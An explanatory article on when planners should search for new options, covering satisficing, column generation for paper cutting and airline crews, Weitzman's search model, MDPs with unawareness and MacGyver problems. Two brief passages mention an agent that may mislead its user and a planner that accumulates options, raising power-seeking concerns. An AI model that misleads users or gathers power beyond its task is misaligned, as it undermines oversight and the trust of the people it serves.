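# When AI planners should look for new options instead of choosing among those they have

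## Choosing among given options and creating new ones

In artificial intelligence and operations research, planning means choosing actions that reach a goal or raise a score. A planner is any system that makes these choices, such as route-finding software, a robot's controller, or a language model working through a programming task. Most planning methods search a fixed set of possible actions for the best one. A smaller body of work covers planners that look for actions outside the set they were given, and when that search is worth the effort and risk.

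A delivery company's software has to get a parcel across town and can pick the best of three listed routes. It might also find a fourth route through an industrial estate, hire a drone, or persuade the customer to accept delivery at an address nearer the depot. Any of these could beat the listed routes, but they differ in kind. The fourth route also involves driving, while the drone is machinery the company has never operated, and the change of address involves persuading the customer rather than finding a better way across town.

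### How a planning problem is set up

The action space is the set of all actions a planner can consider at a given moment, here the three routes. The objective is whatever the planner tries to raise or lower, here the minutes until delivery. An option is any course of action open to someone, whether a planner or a person. (Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, has a narrower technical use of "option" for a reusable sequence of actions. That sense plays no part here.)

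The standard model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) defines it as a tuple (S, A, P, R), where S is the set of states the world can be in, A is the set of actions, P gives the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and R gives the reward for that move. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) formally defines the planner's aim as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

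Suppose the ring road usually takes 30 minutes but has a one-in-five chance of a jam, which makes it 60. Its expected time is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 36 minutes. The road through the centre always takes 35 minutes and the coast road 50, so the planner sends the van through the centre. A drone would take 12 minutes, but A doesn't include a drone, and the planner can't add one by computing with these four ingredients.

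Minutes are also only a measurable proxy for what people want. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), the economist Herbert Simon traced his interest in such proxies to a 1934–35 field study of Milwaukee's public playgrounds. The school board and the public works department ran the playgrounds jointly and seemed to agree on the aims, but they kept quarrelling over how to split money between maintenance and play supervision. Nobody could measure how much good recreation a dollar spent on either would buy. So the public works administrator judged spending by the condition of the playgrounds as green space in a grey city, and the recreation administrator judged it by whether children played together with adult guidance. Simon argued more generally that when people cannot connect a goal to actions, they judge by a subgoal that they can connect to actions,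 and that more than one such subgoal is always available.

A proxy that works for the listed options may fail for a new one. Suppose a planner uses delivery time as a proxy for what the customer wants. If it is choosing between three roads for a van, the fastest is probably the one the customer would choose. But a drone that drops the parcel on a wet lawn after 12 minutes would score better than any van, even though the customer might not want that.

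### Three kinds of widening

Widening the action space means adding options the planner could not consider before. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon distinguished the alternatives objectively open to a person from the smaller set the person "considers". The two sets can differ for at least three reasons.

Sometimes a rule defines the whole set of options, but the set is too large to list. The rules of chess fix every legal move, yet Simon reckoned that eight moves by each player from a middle-game position allow about 10²⁴ variations. He cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each of the two positions he tried by looking for clearly won positions and following only the lines that might lead there. *Greedy Is Enough* (2026) describes a similar situation for language models choosing software tools, where a great many tools may be available but only a few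 make any real difference to the reward. A set that is enormous in principle can still be narrow in practice. A language model can output any text, but according to *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), reinforcement learning mostly refines behaviour the model already tends towards. The paper proposes having the model write out a strategy in words before it acts, and encouraging varied strategies during training.

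In other cases the action already exists, but the planner is unaware of it. Halpern and colleagues give the example of a first-time video-game player who thinks the arrow keys are the only controls, when the game also responds to eye movements in front of a webcam. Their practical example is a humanoid robot with more than 20 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), which has far too many possible movement sequences for its designers to go through. They can program it by hand to walk on a level floor, but they can hardly do the same for uneven rocks. The robot is physically capable of some sequence that would work, but nobody knows which one. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) develops the same model for such robots. The fourth delivery route is another example, because the road through the industrial estate already existed.

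In other cases, the action may not exist until someone builds it. A planner can write a program or train a new skill. For example, the maintenance agent in *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent System for Bridge Operation and Maintenance* (2026) adds actions at a user's request. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this kind of step as a shift from tool user to tool creator. A drone service would also have to be built, which would require a contract, a landing spot and booking software.

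The kinds of widening are not sharply separated. Halpern and colleagues point out that anyone can in principle describe a proof technique in English, so a method no mathematician has thought of is already in the set of English texts. But no mathematician searches that set, so the kind of widening a case involves depends on the description the planner can work with. The kind of widening then affects what would help the planner: a better way of narrowing the search, a hint that something is missing, or materials and a means of testing what it makes.

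This differs from exploration in the ordinary sense of reinforcement learning, which means trying known actions to learn their effects. The textbook case is the multi-armed bandit, which Murphy explains using a row of slot machines with different, unknown payout rates. The player has to try the machines to find out which is best, but can see all of them from the start. Some algorithms do this kind of exploration very reliably. RMAX, by Brafman and Tennenholtz, assumes that each action earns the highest possible reward until the planner has tried it often enough to replace that assumption with observations. This leads the planner to try actions it knows too little about.

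The trick only works if there is an entry to attach the guess to, and an action the planner is unaware of has none. An action nobody has built also has no effects to learn. In a set of 10²⁴ lines of play, every line has an entry in principle, but there are too many to try, so the planner needs a way to come up with good candidates first.

### Stopping at good enough

Classical economists wrote little about where options come from, because they assumed that decision makers knew all of them. Psychology experiments also often leave out how people come up with options. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, observe that experimenters usually give participants a set of buttons or objects to choose from, whereas a person who has missed a train has to think of ways to spend the wait.

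Simon's alternative was satisficing, which means examining options one at a time and taking the first that is good enough. He called the threshold for "good enough" the aspiration level. In his example of a house sale, the seller sets an acceptance price each day and takes the highest offer above it, if there is one. The optimal price for a given day equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting and setting prices optimally from then on. If the seller also fixes a last day on which the house will certainly sell, the seller can calculate the prices by working backwards from that day. This calculation requires the probabilities of offers for every remaining day. A seller without them can start with a high price and adjust it in response to offers until one exceeds it, which Simon thought was the kind of adjustment people can make in practice.

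When no available option meets the decision maker's standard, they can lower the standard or look for more alternatives. Simon described those who tend to keep searching as more persistent. People could work out the right amount of persistence if they knew how much money it costs to discover an alternative, but he argued that they generally do not know this.

People also search for new options for reasons other than the failure of existing ones to meet a standard. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one choice promised either very large profit or ruin, with odds they could not compute. They were extremely reluctant to stay within the permitted answers and tried to invent alternatives that depended less on the uncertain event. This is only what Simon called "crude empiricism", but the behaviour is easy to recognise.

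The evidence is firmer on how people treat an alternative when their current solution already works. In *Information acquisition in Adapt/Exchange decisions* (Müller and Pohl, 2024), participants specified a part that turns over chocolate bars in a wrapping machine. They could adapt the existing part, such as a turning wheel, or exchange it for another type, such as a belt, and could check either against a set of requirements. They did not consistently check both. They checked the new part least often when the old one was applicable without problems, and the checks they did make in that case came from a few people who went straight for the new part. This fits satisficing fairly well. People probably look further even less often in ordinary life, because the experimenters supplied the alternative and participants did not have to think of it themselves.

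Search may also become unstable under satisficing. In *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*, Wall (2021) simulated satisficing managers who adjusted both their aspiration levels and the maximum number of options they examined. As the managers' decisions became more interdependent, their aspiration levels fluctuated, sometimes falling below zero, and their search became intense enough to be potentially destabilising.

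### Exploration and exploitation

A satisficing planner with a 40-minute standard accepts the 35-minute road and never finds out about the drone. The organisation theorist James March (1991) discusses this kind of loss in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. He distinguishes exploitation, which covers refinement, efficiency and carrying things out, from exploration, which covers search, experiment, play and discovery. An organisation that only explores spends resources on experiments and ends up with many undeveloped ideas, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a stable but second-rate practice. March's "exploration" is broader than the slot-machine kind because it includes finding new alternatives as well as learning about known ones.

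March also explained why exploration tends to lose out to exploitation. Its returns are less certain, arrive later, and often go to another part of the organisation. Exploitation brings quicker, more visible returns, and each success makes the organisation better at what it already does, so the next experiment looks worse by comparison. A company that has delivered by van for ten years will find its first month of drone deliveries disappointing, even if drones are the better method.

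He illustrated one side of this with a simulation. Fifty people hold beliefs about 30 facts, and so does an official "code" that stands for the organisation's accepted wisdom. People gradually adopt the code's beliefs, while the code shifts towards the beliefs of those people who are right more often than it is. Over 80 runs per setting, the organisation's beliefs ended up most accurate when the code changed quickly and people conformed slowly. This is because the code can improve only by drawing on people who disagree with it, and quick conformity leaves fewer of them. Nobody has new ideas in this closed version of the model, so the gain comes entirely from preserving the existing variety of beliefs. The simulation is therefore good evidence against settling too early, but rather weak evidence about the value of invention.

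### Proposing an option and carrying it out

A planner that finds the drone can tell the dispatcher about it or book it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) treat these as separate functions to automate. In their model, a machine can gather information, analyse it, select an action and implement it, each to a different degree. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, uses investment to illustrate the difference. A language model can describe a trading strategy, and an agent with the right tools can execute the trades. An agent limited to reasoning tools cannot delete a database, though it may still mislead its user. Stein examined 177,436 tools published for AI agents and estimated, largely from download counts, that tools that directly change something outside the agent rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

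Proposing a new option lets a person reject it, as long as they actually review it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a programming agent, reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single step. If that pattern holds elsewhere, an AI planner should show people a new option as a plan, before it starts acting on it.

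### Five questions about any new option

Whether a planner should widen its action space depends on the case, and mostly on the answers to these questions.

- What prompts the search? It may be a failed standard, as with Simon's satisficer, or a risk nobody wants to run. It may also be a calculation showing that something better would pay, or simply a wish for novelty.
- Who or what judges the result? The judge is whatever scores or approves options: a formula, a proof checker, a learned model, a person. The stopwatch and the customer would give the drone on the wet lawn different marks.
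- Can anyone undo a bad option? A van on the wrong road can turn round. A drone that has come down on a pavement is another matter.
- What does searching cost? In the model of Halpern and colleagues a search that finds nothing still has a price, like a chess player's lost clock time. A planner that does not know how many actions remain undiscovered also cannot tell whether to keep looking.
- Whose choices grow? A choice of pick-up points gives the customer more to choose from. A standing drone contract under the software's control gives the planner more, and a planner that collects options because they are useful for almost any goal starts to raise the worry known as power-seeking.

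## Cutting paper rolls: a calculation that shows when a new option would help

In some planning problems, a planner can decide whether to keep looking for options by calculating, from the ones it already has, whether any missing option would improve its plan.

The standard example comes from paper mills, which make paper in large rolls and cut them into the smaller sizes that customers order. The cutting-stock problem is to fill an order from as few rolls as possible, or at the lowest cost if the rolls differ in price. Suppose the rolls have length 10 and the order is for 30 pieces of length 3 and 20 pieces of length 4. A cutting pattern is one way of dividing a roll, written here as (a, b) for a pieces of length 3 and b pieces of length 4. A pattern fits if 3a + 4b is at most 10. Only (3, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 1) leave no room for another piece, so the useful patterns for this order are easy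 to list. With many piece lengths, the list becomes too long to write out.

Gilmore and Gomory (1961), in *A Linear Programming Approach to the Cutting-Stock Problem*, proposed starting with a few patterns and making others only when they would help. In their words, "we simply create a useful column by solving an auxiliary problem" instead of searching a vast list. A column is the list of numbers that describes one pattern in the planner's table, and the method is usually called column generation.

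### Putting a price on each piece

Suppose the planner starts with only the patterns (3, 0) and (0, 2), and cuts x₁ rolls with the first and x₂ with the second. It must minimise x₁ + x₂, subject to 3x₁ ≥ 30 and 2x₂ ≥ 20, with neither number below zero. This is a linear program because the objective and the limits are all sums of variables multiplied by fixed numbers, and the variables can be fractions. The best plan cuts 10 rolls with each pattern, 20 in total, and wastes 30 units of paper.

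Solving a linear program also gives a dual price for each requirement, which is how much the minimum would rise if the requirement rose by one unit. Here the price is 1/3 of a roll for a piece of length 3 and 1/2 of a roll for a piece of length 4.

The planner can use these prices to value a pattern it has never used. A roll cut as (2, 1) gives two pieces worth 1/3 each and one worth 1/2, for a total of 7/6 of a roll. The reduced cost of an option is its cost minus the value of what it supplies, here 1 − 7/6 = −1/6. A negative reduced cost means the option would lower the total cost. Each roll cut as (2, 1) replaces two-thirds of a roll cut as (3, 0) and half a roll cut as (0, 2), which saves a sixth of a roll.

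The planner adds (2, 1) and solves the linear program again. Cutting 15 rolls this way produces all 30 pieces of length 3, which saves 15 × 1/6 = 2.5 rolls and reduces the total to 17.5. The plan no longer uses (3, 0). For each of the two patterns still in use, the pieces cut from a roll must together be worth exactly one roll, so the new prices are 1/4 for a piece of length 3 and 1/2 for a piece of length 4.

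| Pattern | Length used | Value at prices 1/3 and 1/2 | Value at prices 1/4 and 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 9 | 1 | 3/4 |
| (0, 2) | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 10 | 7/6 | 1 |

At the new prices no pattern is worth more than one roll, so the search stops. This also proves that the plan is optimal. The whole order is worth 30 × 1/4 + 20 × 1/2 = 17.5 rolls, so filling it takes at least 17.5 rolls, or 18 if the mill cuts only whole ones. Eighteen are enough, because 15 rolls cut as (2, 1) and three cut as (0, 2) fill the order with one piece of length 4 left over. Adding up the lengths would not have ruled out 17 rolls, since the order totals 170 units and 17 rolls hold exactly that much.

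Finding a good whole-number plan is often harder than this. Gilmore and Gomory suggested rounding the fractional plan up, or rounding it down and cutting the missing pieces separately. They thought the extra cost would usually be small when the plan uses each pattern many times. But the best whole-number plan may need a pattern that the best fractional plan does not use, so exact methods keep generating patterns while they test different ways of removing the fractions.

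### Searching the patterns nobody has listed

Finding the most valuable pattern at given prices is a knapsack problem, in which the planner packs pieces into a roll of length 10 to maximize their total value. Gilmore and Gomory first tried a quick method that starts with the kind of piece with the highest price per unit of length, packs as many as will fit, then moves on to the next kind. At the first set of prices in the example, a piece of length 4 is worth 1/8 per unit and a piece of length 3 only 1/9. The quick method therefore packs two pieces of length 4 and leaves 2 units unused, which gives a pattern worth exactly 1. A planner that used only this method would stop at 20 rolls.

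An exact search tries each possible number of pieces of length 4 and fills the rest of the roll as well as possible. The roll is worth 1 with none of these pieces, 7/6 with one, and 1 with two. For larger problems, Gilmore and Gomory used dynamic programming, which builds up the best value for every length by adding one kind of piece at a time. Their example has three piece lengths and three sizes of roll. The quick method found five useful patterns, which lowered the cost from 240 to 173⅓, but it failed to find another. Dynamic programming found a sixth, which lowered the cost to 170. A failed search therefore proves that no better pattern exists only if the search was exact.

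An exact search also gives an upper limit on how much the planner could gain from patterns it has not yet found. *Column Generation* (Lübbecke, 2010) gives a formula for this limit. When the aim is simply to use few rolls, it amounts to dividing the current total by the value of the best pattern. After the first search in the example, this gives 20 ÷ (7/6), or about 17.1 rolls, so no collection of patterns could save the mill more than 2.9 of its 20 rolls. The mill could stop there if a saving of that size were not worth more computing.

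Uchoa and Sadykov (2024), in *Kantorovich and Zalgaller (1951)*, describe a Soviet book that contained a complete version of the method ten years before the 1961 paper. In 1939 the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had assumed that planners could list all relevant patterns beforehand. By 1951 he and Viktor Zalgaller were generating patterns as needed, after Zalgaller had worked on metal cutting at a railway car factory in Leningrad. In one of their examples, they add a new pattern because its pieces are worth 46/45 of a bar. They solved the knapsack problem by sliding one sheet of paper over another, semi-transparent one. They called the dual prices "indices", probably to avoid an ideological quarrel, since Soviet planning officials had condemned Kantorovich's earlier work partly because its multipliers looked like prices.

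Prices also let some people plan while others search for new options. In 1960 George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe extended the approach to large linear programs with many parts. As Uchoa and Sadykov explain, a central agency can announce prices for shared resources, and separate units can reply with their best offers at those prices. The units can find options that improve the plan without knowing all of it.

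### Why paper is an easy case

A rule defines every possible cutting pattern before the search begins. The planner has not listed (2, 1), but it can construct that pattern from the lengths of the roll and the pieces. It could not come up with the idea of joining two offcuts or asking the customer to accept a different length, because no solution to the knapsack problem describes either one.

The prices can still help the mill judge an option that a person brings from outside. Suppose a supplier offers rolls of length 11. At the final prices, the best way to cut one gives one piece of length 3 and two of length 4, which are together worth 1.25 ordinary rolls. The mill should consider the offer if a longer roll costs less than 1.25 times as much as an ordinary one. But the prices hold only for modest changes to the current plan, and they shift as the plan changes. For example, the price of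 a piece of length 3 fell from 1/3 to 1/4 as soon as the mill started using (2, 1).

The objective is also exact, because the mill wants to use few rolls and the planner counts rolls. A longer list of patterns therefore can't make the best plan worse, since the planner can leave any extra pattern unused. If changing the knives between patterns takes an hour that the objective leaves out, this guarantee covers the number of rolls but not the mill's real costs. The rule that defines a pattern can include practical limits. Gilmore and Gomory (1963) adapted their method to full-scale paper trimming in *A Linear Programming Approach to the Cutting Stock Problem*, and Uchoa and Sadykov note that this version included limits on the number of knives. A large paper mill was already using it routinely.

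Finally, testing a cutting pattern in a calculation harms nobody. The planner can add a thousand patterns, discard most of them and send only the final plan to the cutting machine. Mistakes during the search waste computing time, but no one has to reverse them.

### Scheduling airline crews

Airlines use the same method on a much larger scale to choose crew pairings. A pairing is a sequence of flights that a crew works over one or more days, starting and ending at its home base. Together, the chosen pairings have to cover every flight at the lowest cost. *Column Generation and the Airline Crew Pairing Problem* (Anbil, Forrest and Pulleyblank, 1998) reports that one fleet with 773 flights had about 100 trillion possible pairings. Each pairing has to obey rules, such as those on flying time, rest and connections. At one large American airline, for example, a crew could fly at most eight hours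 in a duty day and needed at least 40 minutes between connecting flights.

A pairing corresponds to a cutting pattern, and each flight has a dual price. A new pairing is useful if it costs less than the sum of its flights' dual prices. Since a pairing is a route through the timetable, the planner can look for a useful one by subtracting each flight's dual price from the cost of flying it and then calculating the shortest path.

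American Airlines' 1991 crew-pairing system saved it more than $20 million a year, according to *Recent Advances in Crew-Pairing Optimization at American Airlines*. The airline had also sold the system to ten other major airlines and a railway. But Anbil and colleagues note that the system improved its plans piece by piece, without a guarantee of reaching the best one. United Airlines' system worked in a similar cycle, with one program creating pairings and another choosing among them, and saved $16 million a year according to *Flight Crew Scheduling*.

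The largest case with detailed results is one month of an airline's timetable, with 46,588 flights and seven crew bases. Desaulniers, Lessard and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic constraint aggregation for solving very large-scale airline crew pairing problems*, solved it in about 61 hours, against 92 hours for a standard column-generation method. Their pairings cost 9.3% less, and crews travelled as passengers on 740 flights instead of 1,224. Desaulniers and colleagues estimate that a 1% saving is typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year to a medium-sized airline. Both methods were versions of column generation, so the 9.3% measures the benefit of a better search. The standard version planned the month in two-day windows and the new one in seven-day windows, which let it account for more of each pairing's later effects.

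At this size, unlike with the paper rolls, a search that finds no better pairing doesn't prove that none exists. The planner keeps about 25 running totals for each partial pairing, such as the hours worked so far, and an exact search would compare all of them before discarding one partial pairing in favour of another. To save time, Desaulniers and colleagues compared only five main totals, so their search may discard the beginning of a useful pairing. On seven smaller timetables, with 1,011 to 7,527 flights and simpler rules, they could search exactly, and the cost of their plans was on average within 0.19% of a proven lower limit.

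Railways also use column generation to schedule crews. Van Rossum (2026), in *Branch and Price for Railway Crew Scheduling*, calls it the dominant method and tests an exact version on 100 problems with up to 3,016 tasks. The average gap between the plans and the proven limit was below 1% across all problem sizes. This was mostly due to shortcuts that find good schedules early, because further exact searching did little to raise the limit. In practice, then, column generation is very good at finding options but less good at proving that none remain.

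### Searching when each look costs money

Column generation needs a formula for the value of an option nobody has tried. Without one, a planner may have to pay to learn that value, as when a company develops a new process to find out how much it would save. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) models this problem as a set of closed boxes, each containing an unknown reward. The searcher, called Pandora, pays a fee to open a box and can stop at any time, keeping the best reward she has found.

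His solution gives each box a reservation price, z, also known as its reservation value. If the result comes at once, z is the number that satisfies

c = E[max(X − z, 0)],

where c is the fee, X is the unknown reward and E stands for the expected value. The right-hand side is the average amount by which the box would improve on a reward of z already in hand, counting zero when it would not. The searcher opens the box with the highest z first, and stops when the best reward in hand is above the z of every box still closed.

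Suppose the rewards are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and opening a box costs 0.02. If the searcher already has a reward of z, the expected gain from opening another box is (1 − z)²/2. Setting this equal to 0.02 gives 1 − z = 0.2, so z is 0.8. If she has 0.6, the expected gain is 0.08, four times the fee. If she has 0.85, it is only about 0.011, less than the fee, so she should stop. If there are plenty of boxes, she opens five on average, pays an average of 0.10 in fees and keeps a reward averaging 0.9.

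Weitzman's formula gives the threshold that Simon's satisficer often has to find by trial and error. Unlike the planner at the paper mill, Pandora can stop before she has ruled out a better option. With 0.85 in hand, she still has a 15% chance of finding something better in the next box, but the expected improvement is too small to justify the fee.

The rule can favour an option that looks worse by every usual measure. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop either or both of two processes but will use only one. The alpha process costs 15 and saves either 55 or 100, with equal probability. The omega process costs 20, takes twice as long to develop, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. The company should still develop omega first, because it can turn to alpha if omega fails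 and won't need alpha if omega succeeds. The reservation prices give the same order, at about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha.

Starting with omega is only slightly better, worth 56.3 compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. Omega is a long shot, so it is worth trying first only if the company can fall back on alpha. If the company can afford to develop only one process, it should choose alpha.

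Weitzman mentions in a footnote that the model can include a chance that opening a box causes a catastrophic accident, which ends the search and wipes out the rewards. In the example with rewards between 0 and 1, a 1% chance of an accident at each look lowers z from 0.8 to about 0.76, and a 10% chance lowers it to about 0.58, so a searcher with something to lose should settle for a smaller reward. This version still counts only the loss of Pandora's own reward, so harm to other people would have to be added to the fee.

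### What the stopping rule needs to know

The calculation assumes that the searcher knows the probability of each reward. Suppose she believes that rewards range from 0 to 1. If they actually range from 0 to 0.7, she will hold out for 0.8 and pay to open every box without finding it, when she should have stopped at about 0.53. If they range from 0 to 2, she will stop at 0.8 when she should have held out for about 1.72. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that a searcher who learns the probabilities as she goes can still use reservation prices, for a large class of learning rules. This helps when the rewards she finds early are a fair guide to later ones.

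The rule also assumes that opening a box reveals its exact value. If the inspection is inaccurate, the searcher tends to stop at an option she has overrated. Weitzman also assumed that the reward in one box carries no information about the others, and that Pandora can return to any reward she has already seen. When one prototype's success makes similar designs more likely to work, it may be worth opening a box mainly to learn about the others, and Weitzman found no simple rule for that case. A seller cannot go back to the best offer once the bidder has left, so waiting is riskier than the formula implies.

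Pandora has all her boxes in front of her from the start. She knows how many there are and what each costs to open, but not what is inside. Weitzman listed "randomly generated new opportunities" among the things his model left out. A planner that does not know whether another box exists has no probabilities to put into the formula, so it must first estimate its chance of finding one.

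## Agents that know an action is missing

In the Pandora's box problem, the agent knows how many boxes there are, but a video-game player who begins to suspect that the arrow keys are not the only controls has no list of the others. Halpern and colleagues designed their model, the Markov decision process with unawareness (MDPU), for planners in this position. These planners have to decide how long to look for the missing actions, which a planner that suspects nothing would ignore.

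### The explore action

An MDPU adds one action to the ordinary model, explore, which the planner can take in any state. Exploring either reveals a new action, which the planner can then try like any other, or reveals nothing. The model specifies only how likely a discovery is, not how it happens. The discovery probability D(j, t) is the chance that the t-th attempt in a state succeeds, given that j actions remain undiscovered there and the first t − 1 attempts failed.

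Halpern and colleagues assume that having more actions left to find never makes finding one harder. How D, the chance of finding one, changes with t depends on the problem. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone rules out part of the surface with each try, so the chance rises. The chance probably falls for a mathematician looking for a proof, especially if she tries her best ideas first. If exploring means testing possible actions at random, the chance stays the same.

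The planner aims for near-optimal play, which means an average reward close to what it could earn if it knew every action from the start. It should achieve this with high probability, and the designer can make both "close" and "high" as strict as they like.

### When a search can be sure to succeed

The main result depends on D(1, t), the chance that attempt t succeeds when only one action is missing. If the sum of these chances over an endless series of attempts is infinite, the planner can learn near-optimal play. If the sum is finite, and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee this.

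The chance that the first T attempts all fail is the product of their separate chances of failure, (1 − D(1, 1)) × … × (1 − D(1, T)). Since 1 − x is at most e⁻ˣ, this product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the discovery probabilities. So if the sum grows without limit, the chance of failure approaches zero. If the sum is finite, the chance of failure levels off above zero.

Suppose D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)², so the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The chance of failing T times is then

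(1/2 × 3/2) × (2/3 × 4/3) × … × (T/(T + 1) × (T + 2)/(T + 1)).

Neighbouring terms cancel, which leaves (T + 2)/(2(T + 1)). This is about 55% after 10 attempts and stays above one half however long the planner searches. Halpern and colleagues' example otherwise favours the planner, since there is only one state and the planner knows that exactly one action is missing and what that action would earn. If the known action earns r₁ and the missing one r₂, the planner still cannot expect more than (r₁ + r₂)/2.

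If the chance is instead a constant 0.1, the probability that the planner fails all T attempts is 0.9ᵀ, which drops below 1% at the 44th attempt. The table also includes an intermediate case, where the chance falls as 1/(t + 1).

| Chance of success on attempt t | Still not found after 44 attempts | Still not found after 1,000 attempts | Attempts needed to get below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97% | practically 0 | 44 |
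| 1/(t + 1) | 2.2% | 0.1% | 100 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 51.1% | 50.05% | no number is enough |

How fast the sum grows determines how long learning takes. In the middle row it grows like a logarithm, and cutting the risk of failure to a tenth takes ten times as many attempts. Logarithmic growth is about the slowest that still allows learning in polynomial time, the usual standard for a practical algorithm. If the sum grows only like the logarithm of a logarithm, the chance of failure after T attempts falls roughly as 1/ln T, and reducing it to 1% takes something like 10⁴³ attempts. When discovery is that unlikely, Halpern and colleagues advise robot designers to have engineers supply the actions by hand.

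They give an algorithm for the cases where learning is possible, URMAX, which extends RMAX by giving the explore action its own entry in each state. URMAX values exploring in a state as optimistically as RMAX values any untried action, until the discovery probabilities of the attempts in that state add up to ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the acceptable risk of failure. With one state, δ = 4% and a constant discovery probability of 0.1, that takes 47 attempts. URMAX then sets the reward for exploring in that state to minus infinity, which ends the search there.

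URMAX does not need to know how many states or actions exist. It starts with low guesses, then keeps raising them and running again indefinitely. It eventually plays near-optimally, but there may be no way to tell exactly when that begins.

### A guarantee is not the same as a good bet

These results concern average reward over an unlimited run, where the reward lost during a finite search doesn't affect the average. A planner with limited time has to make a comparison more like Pandora's. Suppose the known action earns a reward of 1 a day, the missing one would earn 2, and a day of searching earns nothing. Searching today gives up 1 and has probability D of gaining an extra 1 on every remaining day. It is worthwhile if D times the number of remaining days is more than 1.

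If the planner has 1,000 days in total and a 1/(t + 1)² chance of finding the better action on day t, it should search for 30 days and then give up. By then it has a 48% chance of having found the action. So despite the impossibility result, searching can be worthwhile even when the planner cannot be sure of success.

Both calculations need D, which the planner may not know. Halpern and colleagues treat D as the planner's own estimate and supply it to the algorithm. This is reasonable for random tests in a finite, well-understood space, such as a helicopter's controls, but much harder to justify when the planner is searching for a new kind of idea. If the planner assumes D is always 0.1 when it is actually 1/(t + 1)², URMAX stops after 47 failures, when the risk of having missed the action appears to be below 1% but is actually 51%.

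### A robot that learns to walk

*MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* applies URMAX to a simulated DARwIn-OP, a humanoid robot about 45 centimetres tall with 20 joint motors. The robot had to get from the centre of an arena to its edge, 5 metres away, using any kind of movement. Each action was a half-second sequence of four postures. Three settings for each of six leg joints give about 282 billion possible sequences, most of which make the robot fall over.

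Testing them at random gives a constant chance of discovery, so the sum is infinite and the planner will eventually succeed, but this may take too long to be useful. If only one of the 282 billion sequences worked, the planner would need about 1.3 trillion random tests to bring the risk of missing it below 1%. At half a second each, the tests would take about 20,000 years.

Useful movements were much more common than that. In one 24-hour run, random testing found 89 actions that moved the robot without a fall. A run with only two settings per joint found 131, but its best gait was slower, covering 0.043 metres per action instead of 0.068. In a third run, a human expert gave hints beforehand: a rough order of leg movements, a ready-made way to stand up, finer settings for the ankles, and the tip that the mirror image of a useful action is probably useful too. This run found 180 useful actions,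 and its best gait covered 0.084 metres per action. But bad hints made the robot do worse than random testing.

For comparison, the researchers had the robot perform random sequences, and it never got further than 0.342 metres before falling. Repeating single useful actions produced one stable gait, at less than a tenth of URMAX's best speed. They ran each method only once, so the differences between the URMAX runs are suggestive at most. In the best gait, the robot walked backwards, which an engineer supplying actions by hand might well not have tried.

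The expert's hints also illustrate a theoretical result in the same paper. If an expert's help keeps the chance of discovery above some fixed level, learning time depends on the number of useful actions instead of the much larger number of possible ones. This suggests a compromise between automatic discovery and hand-made actions, in which engineers narrow the search and the robot works out the details.

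### An expert who points out the missing action

A person can also name a missing action while the planner is working. In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, Innes and Lascarides (2019) simulated an expert who does this only when the planner performs badly enough. In one test problem, a robot has to fetch coffee for its owner but at first knows only how to move. If a better action exists, the expert gives advice when the robot's results fall too far short of the best possible or when it takes too long to finish. The expert waits a minimum time between pieces of advice.

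The expert's tolerance affects which actions a planner discovers and how quickly. A robot with a very tolerant expert typically learned to buy and deliver the coffee but never learned that it could pick up an umbrella. The umbrella would have added only a little reward, so the expert didn't point it out. In a larger problem, a factory with 14 actions, the expert's tolerance had a bigger effect on how quickly the planner discovered new actions.

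The expert's advice can also reveal that the planner is missing a fact. Suppose the expert recommends the umbrella on one occasion and advises against it on another, but the two look identical to a robot that does not track rain. The contradiction shows that the robot's description of the world is incomplete, so the robot asks what was different.

Innes and Lascarides prove that their planner approaches near-optimal behaviour, within the expert's tolerance. But they assume that the expert knows the whole problem and never makes a mistake. This removes most of the difficulty of finding new options, because the expert already knows all of them.

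### MacGyver problems

Without an expert, a planner may get a cruder sign that something is missing when it cannot find any plan. In *The MacGyver Test*, Sarathy and Scheutz (2017) study such problems, which they name after a television secret agent who escapes danger with paper clips and rubber bands.

Their definition of a MacGyver problem distinguishes a robot's world, which contains everything its body and sensors allow it to do and perceive, from its subdomain, which is the part of that world it currently knows about. The problem consists of a world, a starting state and a goal that the robot could reach using the actions in its world but not using those in its subdomain.

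In one example, a robot has to move a block without touching it. It knows how to reach, grasp, lift, carry and release, but every plan it can make from these actions involves touching the block. There is a towel on the table. If the robot discovers that it can cover the block with the towel, and that it can push things as well as lift them, it can solve the problem by ordinary planning. In another example, a screwdriver is missing, and a coin could be used in its place.

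Sarathy and Scheutz show that recognising a MacGyver problem is decidable, which means that some procedure always gives the right answer. With finitely many states, a computer can search for a plan in the subdomain and then in the world, and check whether only the second search succeeds. But the task is also EXPSPACE-complete. The memory it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the problem's description, and it is as hard as any other problem with that limit. It must be at least as hard as planning itself, because a robot that knows no actions has a MacGyver problem exactly when its world contains a plan for a goal it has not already reached. A fast way to recognise MacGyver problems would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether a plan exists.

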